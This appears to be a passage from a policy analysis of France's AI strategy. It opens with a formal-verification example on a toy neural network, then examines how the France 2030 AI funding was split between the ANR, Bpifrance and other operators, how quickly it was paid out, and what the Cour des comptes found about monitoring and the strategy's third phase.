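There are far too many such images to test one by one. A formal method called abstract interpretation instead passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Take a tiny network with two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. It computes *h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*), and its output is *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. The system is safe as long as *y* stays above −0.5. The simplest check goes as follows:

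1. *a* + *b* lies between 0 and 2, so *h*₁ does too.
2. *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. *y* therefore lies somewhere between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

This range includes unsafe values, so the proof fails even though the network is safe. The check combined the lowest *h*₁, which requires both readings to be 0, with the highest *h*₂, which requires *a* to be 1. Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. When *a* is at least as large as *b*, the output is (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*. When *a* is smaller, *h*₂ is 0 and the output is *a* + *b*. Neither output can be negative, so the network is safe for every possible input.

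The difficulty is the number of cases. Each unit like *h*₂, which may or may not be active, can double it, and 50 such units can produce about a million billion cases. Researchers therefore look for calculations that track how values depend on one another without splitting every case. They can also train networks so that simple checks are more likely to succeed. A sound method never approves an unsafe network, but it may fail to approve a safe one.

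A proof also covers only the requirement that someone has written down. Local robustness guarantees that similar images receive the same label, but that label could be wrong, and nobody has formally defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Formal methods can therefore support the certification of a vision system but cannot replace road tests.

The HOLIGRAIL project aims to make AI frugal. One way to do this is to store a network's parameters less precisely. A network with ten million parameters takes up 40 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter and 10 megabytes at 8 bits, a difference that may determine whether it fits on a small chip in a car. The smaller version can be less accurate, and a safety proof for the original does not automatically apply to it. Embedded systems that people can trust therefore need research on both frugality and safety.

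The consultation of late 2021 missed generative AI, which was not one of the three original themes. The early date only partly explains the omission, because Hugging Face's language model project was already under way, and the State did not commit the programme's first money until October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. Consulting established teams probably favours the subjects they already study. Methods for shrinking and checking networks can also help with language models, which makes the omission less serious, although formal proofs become much harder for models that large.

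The programme produced results quickly once the money arrived. By 2025 it involved 150 researchers and had recruited 150 new doctoral students. Conferences had accepted nearly 90 of its papers, two thirds of them at leading venues. The programme still had €11.5 million to commit at the end of June 2025. It has held open calls for new projects, including one on the mathematics of AI that ended with a decision in December 2025.

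## How the money was divided between the ANR, Bpifrance and others

The ANR's large programmes for training and research dominated the second phase, while other operators handled most of the money for getting AI into products. The Cour des comptes lists the measures in each strand and names an operator for most of them, but it does not give totals by operator. The totals below are sums of its figures for individual measures, in millions of euros of programmed money.

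| Operator | Research and training | Generative AI and computing | Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | Adoption by companies | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ANR | 647.9 | 51.2 | 24.9 | 0 | 724.0 | 68.6% |
| Bpifrance | 0 | 85.0 | 91.4 | 10.0 | 186.4 | 17.7% |
| Caisse des Dépôts | 0 | 0 | 18.7 | 0 | 18.7 | 1.8% |
| No operator named | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 4.7% |
| Operator not yet chosen | 40.0 | 0 | 36.0 | 0 | 76.0 | 7.2% |
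| **Total** | **687.9** | **136.2** | **221.0** | **10.0** | **1,055.1** | **100%** |

The €50 million with no named operator went to a European microelectronics and connectivity project, which the economy ministry's enterprise directorate coordinates. The State had not yet chosen an operator for the AI Faculty France research chairs or for the €36 million linked to Inesia, the AI evaluation institute.

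Two calls, IA Clusters and CMA, make up €560 million of the ANR's €724 million, and without them the agency would have managed less money than Bpifrance. The Caisse des Dépôts runs CMA jointly with the ANR, but even if it managed every AI course in CMA, the ANR would still have about half of the total budget.

The agency's share is 94% for research and training, 38% for generative AI and computing, 11% for embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI, and zero for adoption by companies. The 11% understates its part in embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI, because the court counts the PEPR IA as research although much of the programme concerns those subjects. Counting all of the programme's €73 million under that category instead would raise the ANR's share to 33%, slightly above Bpifrance's 31%. That is an upper limit, since some of the money is for mathematics.

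What mostly decides the operator is who receives the money, even when universities and companies work on the same problem.

### Bpifrance's calls for companies

Bpifrance's largest call in the strategy, at €65.6 million, was for embedded AI. Bpifrance's *Appel à projets : Démonstration et Maturation de solutions d’IA embarquée* sets out its two parts. Part A paid for demonstrators and gave partners two to three years to build AI into a product or industrial process with a clearly identified use. Part B paid for hardware, especially chips that run machine-learning models inside a device, and allowed three to five years for the results to reach the market.

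Part A accepted only collaborative projects worth at least €4 million. A group of companies had to include a small or medium-sized one, and no company could bear more than 70% of the costs. A company could instead work with a research body that bore at least 10% of the costs and kept the right to publish its own results. In part B, a company could apply alone with a project worth at least €2 million.

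The aid covered up to 45% of a small company's eligible costs, 35% of a medium-sized company's and 25% of a large company's. Each rate rose by 15 percentage points for collaborative projects. Grants made up at most 60% of the aid in part A and 75% in part B, and the rest was a repayable advance. A small company with €2 million of eligible costs in a collaborative part A project could therefore receive up to €1.2 million, of which at most €720,000, or 36% of its costs, was a grant.

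The selection criteria, as the trade publication ActuIA summarised them, were largely commercial. Applicants had to present a business plan, put figures on the jobs, investment or patents France would gain, and give a credible measure of their product's energy use. For the IA Clusters, by contrast, finance was only one of the nine areas the panel graded.

This call was also slow. ActuIA gives application deadlines in January, June and October 2022, but the State did not commit any money until May 2023. (The court's table gives May 2003, an obvious misprint.) The ANR's website also listed a call on embedded AI in June 2022. It is unclear whether this was a separate competition that the State later dropped, but the final programme has only one embedded-AI call, and Bpifrance is its operator.

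Two other Bpifrance calls were for generative AI. The first, with €58 million, supports "digital commons", open resources such as data and models that anyone can build on. The Cour des comptes thinks this call helped French companies raise money and encouraged some of them to develop open models, especially for images. The second, with €27 million, pays suppliers and users of generative AI to develop applications together. It was meant to build on the commons and show that the technology is profitable in real use, according to France 2030's *Pionniers de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the specification for a later call.

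The State opened the €27 million call in April 2024 and chose the winners only in summer 2025. One winner is LOGIE AI, which CCI Business (2025) describes as a €3 million, two-year project to put language models into logistics robots that work around people. Its partners include the robot maker Enchanted Tools, the chip company NXP and Inria. Because the call is also meant to spread AI among companies that use it, the 1% of the budget listed under adoption is somewhat too low. Counting the whole call as adoption would raise the share to 3.5%, which is still very little.

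That 1% is IA Booster, the advisory scheme for smaller companies. It works like a funnel:

- More than 20,000 people attended webinars or online training.
- Nearly 1,000 companies completed an online self-assessment.
- About 700 paid for part of an individual study of their data and possible uses of AI.
- About 120 went on to choose a solution and plan its introduction.

Every individual study found at least one simple and inexpensive use for AI, but only about one company in six continued to the last step. Bpifrance had also planned to help companies test their chosen solution, but there was no money for it. The national coordinator's office considers the results mixed, because individual advice is hard to extend to large numbers of companies. That criticism of the method is fair, but the scheme could hardly have shown much effect on adoption when it stopped before the first test.

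The Caisse des Dépôts had only one measure, the frugal AI demonstrators. About a dozen local authorities are using it to develop systems that support their environmental policies.

### The ANR's smaller items

Outside its three main programmes, the ANR's largest item was the €40 million extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer, which it funded through Genci. The machine's capacity rose from 37 to 126 petaflop/s, but researchers were soon asking for more than five times the computing time available. Another €10 million pays for engineers who help researchers use the machine. The court found that the State took a long time to secure these jobs, which caused difficulties for the staff.

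The ANR also manages €24.9 million for a facility that tests edge AI, which is much the same as embedded AI. Another €1.2 million supports ALT-EDIC, an alliance of 25 EU countries that develops language technology and has started talks between owners of cultural data and developers of generative AI.

A few small exceptions make the operator an imperfect guide to how close a project is to the market. Two ANR measures are close to Bpifrance's usual work. One provides €7.9 million for open-source software, especially the machine-learning library Scikit-learn, which the start-up Probabl is turning into a business. The other provides €7 million to help researchers create companies. Conversely, Bpifrance is the operator for DeepGreen, an €18.4 million open-source platform for embedded and trustworthy AI that the CEA, a public research body, helps to lead.

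### Trustworthy AI, from Confiance.ai to Inesia

No single operator is in charge of trustworthy AI. The main effort in the first phase was Confiance.ai, the industrial programme for certifying AI. It put more than a hundred software components online, at various stages of maturity, and published a white paper on critical systems in October 2022. It was part of a wider "grand challenge" that also funded work on the safety of self-driving vehicles and helped French companies take part in setting international standards. According to the Cour des comptes, the challenge lost momentum when its coordinators left, and the State kept incomplete records of the challenge's funding and results.

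In the second phase, the State put more emphasis on places to test AI. The European Union co-funds five facilities where developers can test their models and check that they comply with regulations, free of charge for start-ups. France won a place in all five. Four of them cover health, farming and food, cities, and manufacturing, and Bpifrance manages the State's €7.4 million contribution to these four. The fifth is the ANR's edge-AI facility, run by a consortium called PREVAIL.

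The ANR therefore handles 77% of the French money for test facilities. That share overstates its role in making AI trustworthy, because PREVAIL is largely for prototyping new chips. An efficient chip that works perfectly can still run a model that makes dangerous mistakes. France also coordinates TestAI, which prepares European facilities to assess compliance with the AI Act, but the court gives no separate budget for it.

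Inesia has a different task from Confiance.ai, which dealt with systems built for a known purpose. The institute evaluates the safety of AI models, which may have many uses that nobody specified in advance. It brings together four existing bodies:

- Anssi, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria;
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory;
- PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms.

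The government's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly direct Inesia. The court describes France as the only EU country in the international network of AI safety institutes, yet Inesia's €36 million still had no operator in mid-2025. One reason may be that Inesia is not a legal entity, so an operator would have to sign contracts with its members. The short time since the announcement in January 2025 probably matters more, since other measures took one to three years to receive their first commitments. Meanwhile, the four member bodies can start work with their own staff and budgets.

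### Payments by operator

On 30 June 2025 the ANR's payment rate was almost identical to Bpifrance's, which suggests that the ANR was not unusually slow. The amounts are again sums of the court's figures, in millions of euros.

| Operator or measure | Committed | Paid | Paid as share of committed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ANR | 601.5 | 186.2 | 31% |
| Bpifrance | 159.4 | 49.8 | 31% |
| Caisse des Dépôts | 18.7 | 3.3 | 18% |
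| Microelectronics project | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100% |
| **Total** | **829.6** | **289.3** | **35%** |

The overall rate of 35% is higher than either main operator's because the State had paid the microelectronics money in full. The Jean Zay extension similarly raises the ANR's rate, since buying equipment spends money much faster than a five-year research project does. Without it, the rate is 26%.

The IA Clusters, by contrast, lower the ANR's payment rate. They account for 60% of its commitments but had received only 17% of their money by mid-2025, less than eight months after the Prime Minister's decision. That is not slow for five-year grants. Excluding both the clusters and Jean Zay, the ANR's rate is 42%.

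Bpifrance's embedded-AI call and the ANR's PEPR IA are more closely comparable, because their first commitments came five months apart in 2023. Bpifrance had paid 28% of the money for its call, while the ANR had paid 41% for the PEPR IA despite starting later. The comparison is still rough, because payment rates depend on the instalments in each contract and on how quickly recipients do the work. But the ANR was clearly not the only funder to pay slowly.

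### Doubts about monitoring

The Cour des comptes is more critical of what happens after the ANR has chosen projects and begun to pay them. It finds that the many bodies involved still have trouble sharing information and dividing up their roles, citing in particular the ANR's part in tracking project performance. At the time of the audit, the bodies' financial data still did not fully match, even though the SGPI had introduced better tracking tools in 2024.

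The court attributes these problems to how France 2030 is run, which makes the ANR only partly responsible. The agency can check that a university has hired the lecturers it promised and spent its grant correctly. But to learn whether the grant has increased the number of AI specialists, someone has to define who counts as a specialist and collect comparable figures from every university. The ANR and Inria had not yet decided who would do this for the clusters.

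The court's proposed remedy would greatly reduce the ANR's role. The court wants the agency to concentrate gradually on its generic call, in which researchers choose their own subjects. The State would fund its AI priorities through multi-year contracts with universities and research bodies. Inria's programme agency, which coordinates national research on digital technology, would do more to carry out those priorities.

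This makes most sense for teaching, which depends on permanent posts. It is less convincing as a way to reduce delays, because a different operator would have faced the same ministers and committees. Long-term contracts could also make it harder for newcomers to get funding, unless the State regularly reviewed results and was willing to move money.

Inria would not be a neutral replacement either, because it is a research institute that competes for public money and helps lead the PEPR IA, whereas the ANR has no laboratories of its own.

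### How the third phase divides the work

The government announced a third phase of the strategy in February 2025 and added to it over the following months. One of its main calls, Pionniers de l'IA ("AI pioneers"), opened in September 2025 with a planned budget of €100 million. It funds projects that could transform an industry by solving a difficult technical problem. A press release from France 2030 (2026) lists Bpifrance and Inria's programme agency as its operators, but not the ANR.

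Winners of the call first receive support for an initial phase, after which Bpifrance and Inria assess the technology and its economic prospects. Only projects that remain ambitious enough go on to the next phase. This should limit the money lost on ideas that do not work, and it suits a field where a five-year plan can quickly become outdated. The State chose 23 projects in the first round and 28 in June 2026, and the second group will have its first review in 2027.

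Companies lead 21 of these 28 projects. Public bodies lead the other seven, so the new call also reaches the kind of recipient that the ANR usually funds. Inria leads four of the seven, and two universities and the Paris public hospital group lead one each. One of Inria's projects, CERTISEN AI, combines generative AI with mathematical proof to design reliable communication networks for cars, factories and aircraft. Inria has useful expertise for judging such proposals, but it is also helping to run a competition in which its own teams win money. The press release does not explain how the two operators handle this conflict of interest.

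Bpifrance also plays a large part in the government's July 2025 plan for companies, Osez l'IA ("Dare to use AI"). It offers State-guaranteed loans and runs a successor to IA Booster, in which the State pays 40% of the cost of a study. The plan aims for 80% of small and medium-sized companies and half of very small ones to use AI by 2030. It gives adoption a higher priority than the second phase did.

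The ANR's future role is less certain. The government intends to use CMA to help train 15 million professionals by 2030, while the Cour des comptes wants to end the scheme in its present form. According to a written question from the deputy Antoine Valentin, the government announced another €655 million for AI through France 2030 in June 2026. He did not specify how the money would be divided between operators.

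Even without new programmes, the ANR has several years of work left from the second phase. At the end of June 2025 it still had €415 million to pay on existing commitments, about four times the planned budget of Pionniers de l'IA.
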